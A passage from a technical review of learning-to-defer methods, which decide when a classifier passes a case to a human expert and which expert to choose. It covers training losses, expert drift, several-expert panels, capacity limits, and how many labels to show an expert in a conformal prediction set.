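This estimate of the expert's accuracy is always between 0 and 1. The top label's probability has the same form, with that label's score in place of the defer score, so the system can decide whether to defer by checking which of the two scores is higher. Suppose the exponentials of the scores are 46 for label A, 44 and 10 for the other two labels, and 306 for "defer". The other two labels add up to 54, so label A has a probability of 46/(46 + 54), or 0.46. The expert's estimated accuracy is 306/(306 + 54), or 0.85, so the system defers.

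The expert's formula still includes the labels' scores, so when training corrects a mistake about the expert, it also changes those scores. Montreuil and colleagues remove this link by using a softmax for the labels and an independent output for the expert, each trained only on its own errors. They are mainly concerned with systems that have many experts. A measure of interference in the asymmetric softmax rose from 0.12 with one expert to 0.48 with seventeen, so the case for full separation is weaker with only one expert.

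### Training the two parts together or separately

A simpler way to build such a system is to train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defer when the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then uses capacity on cases the expert could have handled.

Joint training can help when a classifier can only draw a straight boundary between labels and no such boundary works for both of two groups of cases. If the expert is always right about the larger group, the classifier should be fitted only to the smaller one, but a classifier trained alone will be fitted to both groups and may not fit either. In 200 trials on artificial data of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the models separately. The gain came from a setting that left the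 cases the expert got right out of the classifier's own training. Without that setting, the two approaches did equally well.

Joint training had a smaller advantage with neural networks and plentiful data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average, but with only 2,000 training images it reached 70.1%, against 62.3% for separate training. In a test on abusive tweets with a simulated moderator who was less accurate on African-American English, joint training scored 92.9% and separate training 92.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Joint training seems to help mainly when the classifier is weak, because a strong one gains less from specialising.

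Montreuil and colleagues' results fit that reading. In their design, the expert's record does not directly affect the label scores, so training does little to make the classifier specialise. On each of their real data sets, the system was still more accurate than a classifier alone, though all of these tests involved several experts.

Combining two decision makers can also produce a larger disparity between groups than either produces alone. In the tweet experiments, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged as hateful or offensive when they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both groups. Deferring to whichever was more confident produced a gap of 0.45, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

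Often the classifier already exists and retraining it would cost too much, so the deferral rule has to be added afterwards. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. The best rule changes slightly, because it compares the expert with the label the model returns, which may not be the most probable one.

A straightforward way to learn this rule is to give each past case a target of 1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the expert was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. A small additional model learns to predict the target, and the system defers when the prediction is low. Soen and colleagues instead weight the past cases in two ways, once towards those the model handles well and once towards those the expert handles well, and train a scorer to tell the two weightings apart. A case that looks more typical of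 the expert's successes goes to the expert. The user can change the deferral rate by moving a threshold on the score, without retraining.

Soen and colleagues mostly used larger neural networks as experts, so their results are only indirect evidence about people. When the training data were clean, every method did about equally well, including a plain confidence threshold. The methods differed when labels were noisy, some classes were rare or the expert was a specialist. A confidence threshold did very badly in one test with skin images and a specialist expert, because it doesn't depend on what the expert is good at. The simple target of 1, 0 and −1 did well in that test but failed in another with a specialist. Soen and colleagues' method generally came first or second in these harder settings.

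A hospital with a good classifier and a specialist who is about equally reliable on everything loses little by using a threshold instead of a learned rule. The learned rule can help more when the specialist's accuracy is more uneven.

### When there are few records of the expert

Each training record needs the features of a case, its true label and the expert's answer. The losses described above use only whether that answer was right. The true label has to come from a better source than the expert, such as a biopsy or a later outcome. If the hospital used the specialist's own diagnoses as the true labels, the specialist would appear to be right every time and the system would learn to defer every case.

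Few organisations have an expert's answer for every case in a large data set. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to work with fewer answers, using CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty people's answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated a typical annotator and supplied the annotator's answers for only 5,000 photographs. They trained a model on those answers to predict which of another 50,000 photographs the annotator would get wrong, then trained the full system on the supplied and predicted records together.

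| | Accuracy of the system | Share of photographs the classifier kept |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the missing records | 96.3% | 52% |
| Training on labels first, then learning to defer on the 5,000 | 96.0% | 61% |
| Separate models for label and expert | 95.1% | 79% |

The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. Filling in the missing records raised accuracy about one percentage point above this and halved the number of photographs the annotator had to examine. Using separate models did not improve on the annotator's accuracy but cut the annotator's work by four-fifths, which might well be preferable if the annotator's time is expensive.

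An accurate expert also gives the system few mistakes to learn from. At an error rate just under 5%, the 5,000 answers contain only about 240 mistakes, and the system has to use these to work out which kinds of photograph the annotator finds hard.

Other remedies reduce the number of expert answers needed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) mentions active learning, which selects the cases where an expert's answer would teach the system most, and methods for limited annotations and for experts absent from the training data. Two other methods were tested with several experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a training method that asks at most one expert about each case and reached the same accuracy as training on full records with far fewer questions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) replaces training with conformal prediction sets and a short assessment of each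 expert. This approach could match or beat learned rules with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

### When the expert's accuracy changes during the day

All of these methods assume that the expert's reliability doesn't change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They built two systems that account for such changes and compared them with standard learning to defer.

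In their main experiment, CIFAR-10 photographs arrived in sequences of 50, and the system could pass each one to a simulated expert. The expert's accuracy rose and fell over the sequence as a real CIFAR-10H annotator's did. One of the new systems had a separate "defer" output for each of the 50 positions. The other used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, and also received feedback on whether the expert had been right about the last case it deferred. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, averaged over the sequence.

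| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The gain was largest for annotator 454, whose accuracy fell sharply after the thirtieth photograph. From then on, the new systems left more photographs to the classifier, while the standard system applied the same rule throughout. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

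Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual pattern in advance, since removing the feedback reduced the improvement by less than half a point. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, but it still added at most about 0.6 points in the paper's highlighted case, a temporary 15-point drop in annotator 454's accuracy.

Mou and colleagues also ran a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who grew tired over each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. Adapting to the time of day raised the system's AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.84. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the benefit in a real hospital should be smaller.

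### Why single probabilities are a weak basis for deferral

Every rule so far compares a single estimate for the model with a single estimate for the expert. These estimates are least reliable where deferral matters most. On a scan unlike any in the training data, the label probabilities may be badly wrong, and so may the estimate of the expert's accuracy, because it comes from a network trained on the same kinds of scan. Even on an ordinary scan, the estimate of a new doctor's accuracy may be unreliable if it is based on only ten recorded cases.

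*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tested deferral on unfamiliar inputs. The study compared two learned deferral systems with five methods that defer when the model's uncertainty is high, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. A good deferral rule makes the model more accurate on the images it keeps. The learned systems did this at low deferral rates, but one got worse once it deferred more than about 15% of images, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

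When Wundram and Baumgartner added visual noise to the photographs, that same system became less accurate on the images it kept at every deferral rate, so it was deferring the wrong ones. The only two methods that still worked as intended estimate uncertainty by sampling many plausible versions of the network's weights. This favours methods that represent uncertainty about the model itself, although another such method, Monte Carlo dropout, was the worst of the uncertainty-based methods.

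The comparison somewhat disadvantages learned deferral, because both learned systems were trained with a constant penalty for deferring and without records of any particular expert, so they could not learn to use an expert's strengths. The uncertainty methods also have limits, since none of the models classified photographs from a different camera well enough for deferral to be worth testing.

### Using ranges for the model and the expert

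A credal set gives each label a range of probabilities, and the expert's accuracy can have a range as well. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends ranges of this kind when data are scarce or conflicting. The best rule then splits into three cases:

- Defer if the expert's lowest accuracy, minus the fee, is above the highest probability that any label reaches.
- Keep the case if some label's lowest probability is above the expert's highest accuracy, minus the fee.
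- Otherwise, these ranges alone do not settle the matter.

Uncertainty about the expert's accuracy can make it unclear whether to defer, even when the model's prediction is precise. In the unanimous ensemble, A has a probability of exactly 0.46. If a doctor was right about 8 of 10 similar cases, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the doctor's accuracy runs from 49% to 94%. Subtracting the fee of 0.10 leaves 0.39 to 0.84, which includes 0.46, so deferring could be better or worse than committing to A. If the doctor had been right about 80 of 100 cases, the interval would be 71% to 87%. Even the low end would leave 0.61 after the fee, so the system should defer.

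Comparing ranges in this way can be too cautious, because the two quantities are often linked. An expert who is good at recognising B will be right more often if B is more likely. Suppose an expert recognises A 50% of the time, B 80% of the time and C 40% of the time. The expert's overall accuracy is then an average of these figures, weighted by the label probabilities, and it differs between the members of the split ensemble:

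| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is right | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Probability that B is right | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Expert's accuracy minus the fee | 0.510 | 0.546 | 0.525 |

Taken separately, the ranges overlap, because the expert's lowest value is 0.51 and B's highest is 0.52, so the three-way rule does not settle whether to defer. But those two values belong to different members of the credal set. Within each member, deferring beats predicting either label, and the same is true of every blend of the members, so the system can safely defer. A credal deferral rule should therefore compare the options one distribution at a time where it can, and compare separate ranges only when it has no information about how the expert's accuracy depends on the label.

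The components for such a rule already exist. A developer could train an ensemble of networks like those of Montreuil and colleagues, with one set of outputs for the labels and another for the expert, so that each member supplies a matching pair of estimates. The members would need to disagree enough on unfamiliar cases, which they often fail to do in ordinary ensembles. Disputed true labels would also be a problem, because earlier credal methods for deep networks assume precise training labels, as *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) notes.

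No published deferral rule seems to use ranges for both the model's probabilities and the expert's accuracy, so no experiment shows whether such a rule would outperform the standard ones.

The closest work is probably a master's-style extended abstract on fraud detection. 

Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes two systems that become more careful on unfamiliar cases, though both still compare single numbers.

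Pearson's first system measures how densely the training data cover the area around a new case. Where coverage is thin, it pulls its estimate of the expert's accuracy towards the expert's overall average. For example, if the network puts an expert's accuracy at 98% and the expert's average is 80%, the adjusted estimate is about 97% when the case is familiar enough for the network's estimate to get nine-tenths of the weight, and about 84% when it gets only a tenth. These are not simple averages, because Pearson blends the scores from which the percentages are calculated. The adjustment prevents extreme estimates, but an expert may also do worse than average on strange cases, and a single figure of 84% doesn't show that possibility.

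The other system uses a form of conformal prediction that can return an empty set of labels. It includes a label only if the new case resembles the training cases with that label closely enough. If no label qualifies, the system sends the case to a human. All other cases go through ordinary learning to defer. In tests on synthetic bank-fraud data, Pearson found that both systems outperformed existing methods, particularly when the data changed over time.

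A rule with ranges would also need a way to settle the undecided cases. Under the worst-case rule, the hospital would value the doctor with ten recorded cases at the low end of the interval, 0.39 after the fee, and would commit to A at 0.46 instead. The hospital learns whether the doctor is right only on cases it defers, so if it never defers such cases, the doctor's range never narrows, however good the doctor is. Mou and colleagues note a similar problem with experts who recover from a period of poor performance, and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. A hospital could also ask a new doctor to read a batch of old cases with known diagnoses, which would narrow the range before any patient depended on it.

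## Choosing among several experts

A hospital with several doctors also has to decide which one to ask, and the doctor with the best overall record may be a poor choice for a particular case. Suppose Dr Khan is right about 90% of all patients but only 70% of those with A or B, while Dr Lee is right about 85% and 92% respectively. Going by overall accuracy, the hospital would send a case with the prediction set {A, B} to Dr Khan. Among 100 patients who have A or B, Dr Khan would misdiagnose 30 and Dr Lee 8. If each error costs £2,000, choosing Dr Lee for these patients saves £44,000.

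The true label could still be C, which has a probability of 10% in the split ensemble. But even if Dr Khan recognised every case of C and Dr Lee recognised none, Dr Lee would be right more often, 83% of the time compared with 73% for Dr Khan.

### Scoring experts on the remaining labels

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Tim Bary, Benoît Macq and Louis Petit turn this idea into a method that works with any existing classifier and needs no further training:

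1. Build a conformal prediction set for the new case.
2. If the set contains one label, accept it.
3. If it contains several, go through each expert's past cases and keep only those where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set. The expert's score is the share of these cases that the expert got right.
4. Send the case to the expert with the highest score.

A prediction set of two labels is a reason to choose the expert who is best at telling them apart, and a set of nearly all the labels is a reason to choose the expert who is best overall. Some conformal methods can return an empty set. If the method scores labels by one minus their probability, an empty set means no label was probable enough to include, and the case goes to the expert with the best overall record. With adaptive prediction sets, an empty set usually means the classifier gave one label an extremely high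 probability, so the system accepts that label.

The score excludes past cases where the expert's answer fell outside the set, so it can overstate the expert's accuracy. Suppose a doctor saw 40 patients with A or B, diagnosed 18 correctly, confused A with B twice and diagnosed the other 20 with C. The doctor's score for {A, B} is 18 out of 20, or 90%, even though the doctor was right about only 45% of these patients. The score is more appropriate if the doctor has to choose from the set, because C is then not an option.

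The method also never checks whether the chosen expert is likely to do better than the classifier. Bary and colleagues partly make up for this by trying many coverage levels on 700 cases with known answers and keeping the one that gave the highest accuracy.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H and on HAM10000, a collection of 10,000 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. For HAM10000, they simulated nine experts with accuracies from 14% to 80%. They compared the method with four trained systems. The strongest started from an already trained classifier and used a loss from *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023). The table gives the results for one of three neural networks.

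| | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: deferral rate | Skin images: accuracy | Skin images: deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Strongest trained system | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Training-free method | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

On the photographs, the training-free method was slightly less accurate than the other system but left half of the images to the classifier. On the skin images, the two systems were within one percentage point of each other with all three networks, but the training-free method deferred two to five times as many cases. Both systems were far more accurate on the skin images than the classifier or any expert alone.

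The method should work equally well with a set of undominated labels, since the scoring only needs a list of labels, but Bary and colleagues tested it only on conformal sets.

### Ties and short records

A score for two labels uses only a small part of an expert's record. Bary and colleagues gave each expert the same number of past cases for every label. Accuracy levelled off at about 80 cases per label for the photographs and about 10 for the skin images. They used 20 per label for the skin images to be safe, so a score for a pair of skin conditions uses at most 40 cases.

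With fewer cases, the wrong expert can score higher by chance. If the hospital has ten relevant cases for each doctor, Dr Khan will outscore Dr Lee about 5% of the time, and they will tie about 10% of the time. Bary and colleagues suggest breaking ties by overall accuracy or by cost. Using overall accuracy would favour Dr Khan and raise the chance of choosing the wrong doctor to about 15%. If it chose the wrong doctor, the hospital would repeat the mistake for every {A, B} case until the records changed.

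In a larger panel, at least one expert is more likely to score well by luck. If nine doctors are all 70% accurate on a pair and each has ten relevant cases, there is a 77% chance that at least one scores 90% or more. One remedy is to pull scores based on few cases towards the doctor's overall accuracy, as Pearson did for unfamiliar cases. The training-free method gives a score of zero to any expert with no relevant cases, which puts new doctors at a disadvantage.

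### Training an output for each expert

The main alternative is to train a network with one output for each label and one for each expert. Verma and colleagues extend the single-expert surrogate by adding a term for every expert:

−log *q*(true label) − sum over experts of [expert was right] × log *q*(defer to that expert)

Minimizing this loss gives the best rule, under which the model keeps the case if the most probable label is more likely to be right than any expert, and otherwise defers to the expert most likely to be right. The more general loss in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* replaces each expert's bracket with one minus the cost of using that expert, so it can include fees.

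With a softmax, the estimate of each expert's accuracy depends on the outputs for all the others, so one bad output can distort every estimate. Verma and colleagues showed this with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three became more accurate, the softmax system's estimate of the guesser's accuracy generally got worse. A one-versus-all loss did not have this problem. In tests with two to ten experts, the softmax system was sometimes less accurate than a classifier alone on skin and galaxy images, while the one-versus-all system never was.

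Larger panels cause a different problem, which *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces to the sum in the loss. The best output for each label is its probability divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. For the unanimous ensemble, going from one expert who is right 85% of the time to ten such experts lowers the outputs for A and B from about 0.25 and 0.24 to 0.048 and 0.046. The order is still correct, but the gap is a fifth as large, so a real network is more likely to get the order wrong.

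Their remedy credits only one expert for each training case, the one the network currently scores highest among those who got the case right. The divisor can therefore never exceed 2, however many experts there are. They tested this on ImageNet with simulated experts, each a specialist in five breeds of dog. The table shows the error rate of the whole system.

| | 4 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
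| Softmax, all correct experts credited | 42.7% | 48.0% |
| Softmax, one expert credited | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| One-versus-all, all correct experts credited | 45.8% | 66.6% |
| One-versus-all, one expert credited | 42.4% | 42.3% |

The extra experts hurt the one-versus-all loss most, although it had done better in Verma and colleagues' tests. There was a hint of this in the earlier work, where softmax overtook it once there were 20 experts.

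Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real annotators. On one data set, when the number of annotators increased from two to eight, the softmax system's error rose from 15.2% to 16.7%, but it fell from 15.2% to 13.4% when only one expert got the credit. On another, the error rose with both versions of the softmax loss, but less when only one expert got the credit. The guarantee for their method also requires the best expert to add more than anyone else to the chance that somebody on the panel is right. That condition can fail if the best expert is mostly right about the same cases as a colleague.

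*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) points out that a trained system may also fail to use an expert who is needed only occasionally, and then perform little better than one that always defers to the expert who suits most cases.

### When training pays for itself

Standard training requires every expert to answer every training case, which *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* identifies as a central obstacle. It required 72,000 answers from the nine skin experts, compared with 7,560 for the training-free method.

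On the photographs, Bary and colleagues estimate that the strongest trained system, which uses a pre-trained classifier, needs about 11,400 to 17,700 answers per expert to reliably beat the training-free method, which used 1,500. Without the pre-trained classifier, it needs about 17,200 to 25,900. Their headline figure, a 91.3% reduction in answers, is based on the low end of the second range. The equivalent reduction for the first range is about 87%.

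Training can also recover some or all of its cost by reducing deferrals. On the skin images, the trained system made about 25 fewer deferrals per 100 cases. If labelling an old case costs as much as a consultation, a hospital would need roughly 260,000 new cases to recover the cost of the 64,440 extra answers. The number is probably higher, because Bary and colleagues attribute the reduction in deferrals to extra training of the classifier, which a hospital could do without any expert answers.

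Few hospitals would keep the same panel of doctors for that long. When a doctor joins or leaves, a standard trained system usually needs retraining, but the training-free method needs only the new doctor's answers to some old cases (140 in the skin experiment).

The best argument for training a rule is that an expert's skill can vary among cases with the same label. A doctor might distinguish A from B very well in adults but badly in children. The training-free score averages over both groups, whereas a trained rule can send the adults to this doctor and the children to someone else. A large organisation with a stable panel of experts, plenty of records and this kind of variation should train a rule, but most others should start with the training-free score.

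### Asking several experts about one case

If extra opinions are cheap, the system can consult several experts and combine their answers. Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose a set of experts, then take a majority vote. In a simulation with ten experts, only one or two of whom were reliable on a given case, this method was about 90% accurate, while a vote among the five highest-ranked experts was less than 80% accurate.

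Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use the prediction set to choose which experts vote. Every expert first gives a label, and the system ignores any label outside the set. It then works out which remaining label the answers support best, given how often each expert makes each kind of mistake. The experts whose answers support that label choose again from the prediction set, and their majority choice becomes the final label.

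Suppose one doctor says A and two say B. The first doctor recognises 90% of A cases, which gives odds of 9 to 1. The other two each recognise 70% of B cases, which gives odds of 2.33 to 1 each, or 5.4 to 1 when multiplied. The system favours A and keeps only the first doctor, although a simple majority would choose B. An accurate expert usually stays in the vote only if they had already given the favoured label, so the initial weighing probably accounts for most of the benefit.

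With five simulated experts on CIFAR-10H, the method was 98.5% accurate, compared with 97.7% for one expert choosing from a prediction set and 96.3% for the classifier alone. Multiplying the odds assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently, but doctors who trained together may well make the same mistakes. At the hospital's fee of 0.10 per consultation, four more opinions would also cost 0.40 and prevent less than 0.01 errors per case.

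### Experts with limited time

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study experts who can each take only a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best rule subtracts a penalty from each expert's expected accuracy and picks the expert with the highest result. The penalty is larger for experts in greater demand.

Suppose half the deferred cases are {A, B}, where Dr Lee is 92% accurate and Dr Khan 70%, and half are {A, C}, where Dr Lee is 90% accurate and Dr Khan 85%. Dr Lee is better at both but has time for only half the cases. Subtracting a penalty of 0.10 from Dr Lee's accuracy to account for this limit leaves 0.82 against Dr Khan's 0.70 for {A, B}, and 0.80 against 0.85 for {A, C}. Dr Lee therefore gets every {A, B} case, where the advantage over Dr Khan is larger, and Dr Khan gets every {A, C} case.

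In practice, the system has to learn both how accurate each expert is and how large a penalty to put on choosing them. Wu and colleagues raise an expert's penalty whenever that expert gets more than the agreed share of cases, and let it fall again afterwards. On images, text and tabular data, their method beat random assignment under the same limits, including in a test that paired a human annotator with a neural network. Because the limits kept cases going to every expert, the system continued to learn about all of them without deliberate experiments. This would help with a new doctor whom a cautious rule would never consult. In the tests, however, the system learned the correct answer immediately after each case, which rarely happens in medicine.

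Giving each expert a fixed share of cases doesn't account for how many are waiting. *Optimal Scheduling in a Question-Answering Forum of Knowledge Workers* (2026) gives a rule that weighs each expert's skill against their backlog. If Dr Lee has a skill of 0.92 and one case waiting, and Dr Khan has a skill of 0.70 and none, the rule sends the next case to Dr Khan. The rule is designed to handle as many requests as possible, so it suits a help forum better than a clinic where a wrong answer can injure someone.

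A queue can also change whether the system should defer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues add a penalty for every round a case waits. The system defers when the model's chance of being right is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the threshold would be 75%. In the final round, their formulas give a threshold of 69% when no cases are waiting and 35% when four are. A case like the unanimous ensemble's, where the best label has a 46% chance of being right, should then go to an expert only if two or fewer cases are waiting.

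Saketos and colleagues also deal with missing feedback, since the model's prediction can be checked only after an expert has reviewed the case. Their algorithm uses a low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews, so that an early overestimate doesn't stop it from deferring.

The study tested its algorithm with language models that answered each question 20 times, using the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. Agreement was a poor guide on medical exam questions, where the two main models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A simple rule that used the agreement level without correcting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the algorithm. On mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, the simple rule was competitive. The study treats the experts as a single pool that is always right,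 so it doesn't address which expert to ask.

### Choosing what to send with the case

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information that comes with the case. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose the expert and the extra information together. The best rule is to find the extra information, which may be none, that gives the lowest loss with each expert, and then compare the experts.

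Suppose retrieving a patient's old scans costs 0.05. The scans reduce the generalist's error rate from 42% to 8% but the specialist's only from 15% to 13%. With the usual fee of 0.10, the costs are as follows.

| | Without old scans | With old scans |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Generalist | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The hospital should send the case and the scans to the generalist. If it had chosen the doctor before deciding what information to send, it would have chosen the specialist and incurred a loss of 0.25.

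One natural way to train a system to choose both an expert and the extra information to send them is to multiply a loss for the first choice by a loss for the second, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can select the wrong expert. In their example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first expert and send nothing extra. With one common choice of loss, the trained system instead compares twice the square root of the product of each expert's two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. It therefore rejects the first expert because of the high penalty for sending them extra information, even though it should not send any.

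One solution is to use a single expert, without extra information, as a reference. For every other combination of expert and information, the system estimates two error rates, one for cases the reference expert gets right and one for the rest. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. The reference expert's result is available for every training case, so even cases without the extra information improve the estimates.

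Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking, where the extra information was passages from a search, and on fraud detection, where it was details such as the payment method and device. The method had the lowest average cost at every price they tried, but the gains were small. In one fact-checking comparison, it reduced the cost from 0.584 to 0.576. When the budget for buying information during training was limited, buying one source for many cases usually worked better than buying every source for a few. All the experts in these tests were models, so it is unclear how well a system could predict which information would help a particular doctor.

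## Designing the prediction set an expert sees

A system that consults an expert can also show the expert a prediction set. The designer has to decide how many labels to show and whether the expert must choose from the set (a strict display) or may give any label (a lenient one).

### How many labels to show

With a strict display, the expert is right only when the set contains the true label and the expert picks it. The expert's accuracy is therefore the coverage multiplied by the accuracy on cases where the set contains the true label. Smaller sets lower the coverage and usually raise the accuracy on those cases. The figures for an imaginary doctor might be as follows.

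| Coverage | Accuracy when the set contains the true label | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (every label shown) | 76% | 76% |
| 98% | 88% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 80% | 98% | 78% |

The top row shows the doctor's result without help. Moderate coverage improves that result by about ten percentage points, but nearly all of that gain disappears when the lists are very short.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, search for the coverage level that gives the expert the highest accuracy. A conformal threshold always equals one of the calibration scores, so 1,500 calibration cases allow at most 1,500 settings. The coverage of each setting is easy to measure, but the expert's accuracy is harder to measure because nobody has observed the expert working with every setting.

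They estimate it from the expert's unaided record. Suppose that when the true label is B, a doctor answers B 60% of the time, A 30% and C 10%. If the doctor has to choose from {A, B}, the model keeps the ratio of 60 to 30, so the doctor picks B 67% of the time. With {B, C}, the ratio is 60 to 10, and the doctor picks B 86% of the time. Removing A helps more than removing C because this doctor mistakes B for A more often than for C.

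This is a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for predicting choices. It assumes that removing one option doesn't change the relative appeal of the others, but people often violate this assumption. If the doctor switched every C answer to A, showing {A, B} would leave the doctor's accuracy on B at 60%. Straitouri and colleagues simulated violations this severe, where a smaller set helped only if it contained a single label. The expert still benefited when the classifier was accurate, because many of the sets contained only the true label.

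Their main test used the CIFAR-10H photographs and a simulated expert who was right 94.7% of the time alone.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Expert with the best fixed-length list | Expert with conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PreResNet-110 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| DenseNet | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

Conformal sets did better than fixed-length lists because they can be short for easy photographs and long for hard ones. But no real person used these sets. The expert's answers were simulated with the same logit model that chose the coverage level, which favours the method.

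On artificial data, an expert and a classifier that were each right half the time reached 68% accuracy together. A classifier that was right only 30% of the time did not lower the accuracy of an expert who was right 90% of the time, because the search can always return a set containing nearly every label.

### Learning the coverage level from real answers

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) drops the model of the expert and tests coverage levels on real people. This is a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and must balance testing new options against using the best one so far. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns only about the option it has just tried, so it is slow when there are 120 options.

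Their shortcut is an assumption called monotonicity: a person does no worse with a smaller set, as long as it still contains the true label. Conformal sets for the same case are nested, so each higher coverage level either adds labels or changes nothing. Suppose a blurry photograph shows a cat and there are five settings:

1. {dog}
2. {dog, cat}
3. {dog, cat, bear}
4. {dog, cat, bear, bird}
5. every label

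If someone answers "cat" with setting 3, monotonicity implies that they would also have been right with setting 2. They would certainly have been wrong with setting 1, which leaves out "cat". If they answer "bear" instead, they would also have been wrong with settings 1, 4 and 5.

The algorithm starts with the middle setting, so each answer settles at least half of those that remain. With 120 settings, about seven answers are enough to get a result for every setting, whereas an ordinary algorithm needs 120. The algorithm then discards any setting whose plausible range of accuracy lies entirely below another's. The true label has to become known after each answer, which limits the method's use in medicine.

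A weak form of monotonicity says that people do no worse with smaller sets on average, and researchers can test this by showing different sets to different people. The shortcut needs a strong form, which applies to the same person looking at the same case. Nobody can test that directly, because a person who has already seen an image can't judge it afresh with a different set. In the experiment described below, participants were more accurate with smaller sets except on easy images, which they nearly always got right anyway. The method also worked fairly well when monotonicity was violated. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez scrambled the results to break the pattern on every image, one version of their algorithm found a coverage level whose accuracy was 3.8% below the best.

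### Strict and lenient displays

The same paper reports the main experiment on whether people should be allowed to choose labels outside the prediction set. In it, 2,751 people recruited online gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs distorted with visual noise. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as cat, truck or oven. The researchers calibrated a neural network on 120 of the photographs, worked out every prediction set the method could produce for each image, and tested all 19,200 combinations of image and set. The strict questionnaires offered only the labels in the set, while the lenient ones added an "Other" option that let participants pick any remaining label.

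People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. The strict display gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive coverage level. At very low coverage, accuracy with both displays approached that of people working alone, because many sets were empty and both displays then offered all 16 labels. Online learning also found a better coverage level than the 2022 model of the expert did. In later work that reused these answers, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez conclude that restricting people's choices can make them more accurate than they or the classifier would be alone.

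Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the lenient display's weaker results by comparing two kinds of answer. Participants sometimes chose the true label when it was outside the set, but more often they answered wrongly when it was in the set. This explanation is incomplete, because some of those wrong answers were other labels from the set, which the strict display would also have allowed. It would be more informative to count how often participants chose a label outside a set that contained the true one.

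The participants were members of the public, and they were shown the same images of everyday objects that the classifier was given. A doctor who has examined the patient may have good reasons to reject every label on the list. The experiment therefore supports strict displays mainly for tasks where the person has no information that the model lacks. Repeating it with doctors would be expensive, since it cost £7,150 with members of the public.

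### Limiting the errors that a strict display forces

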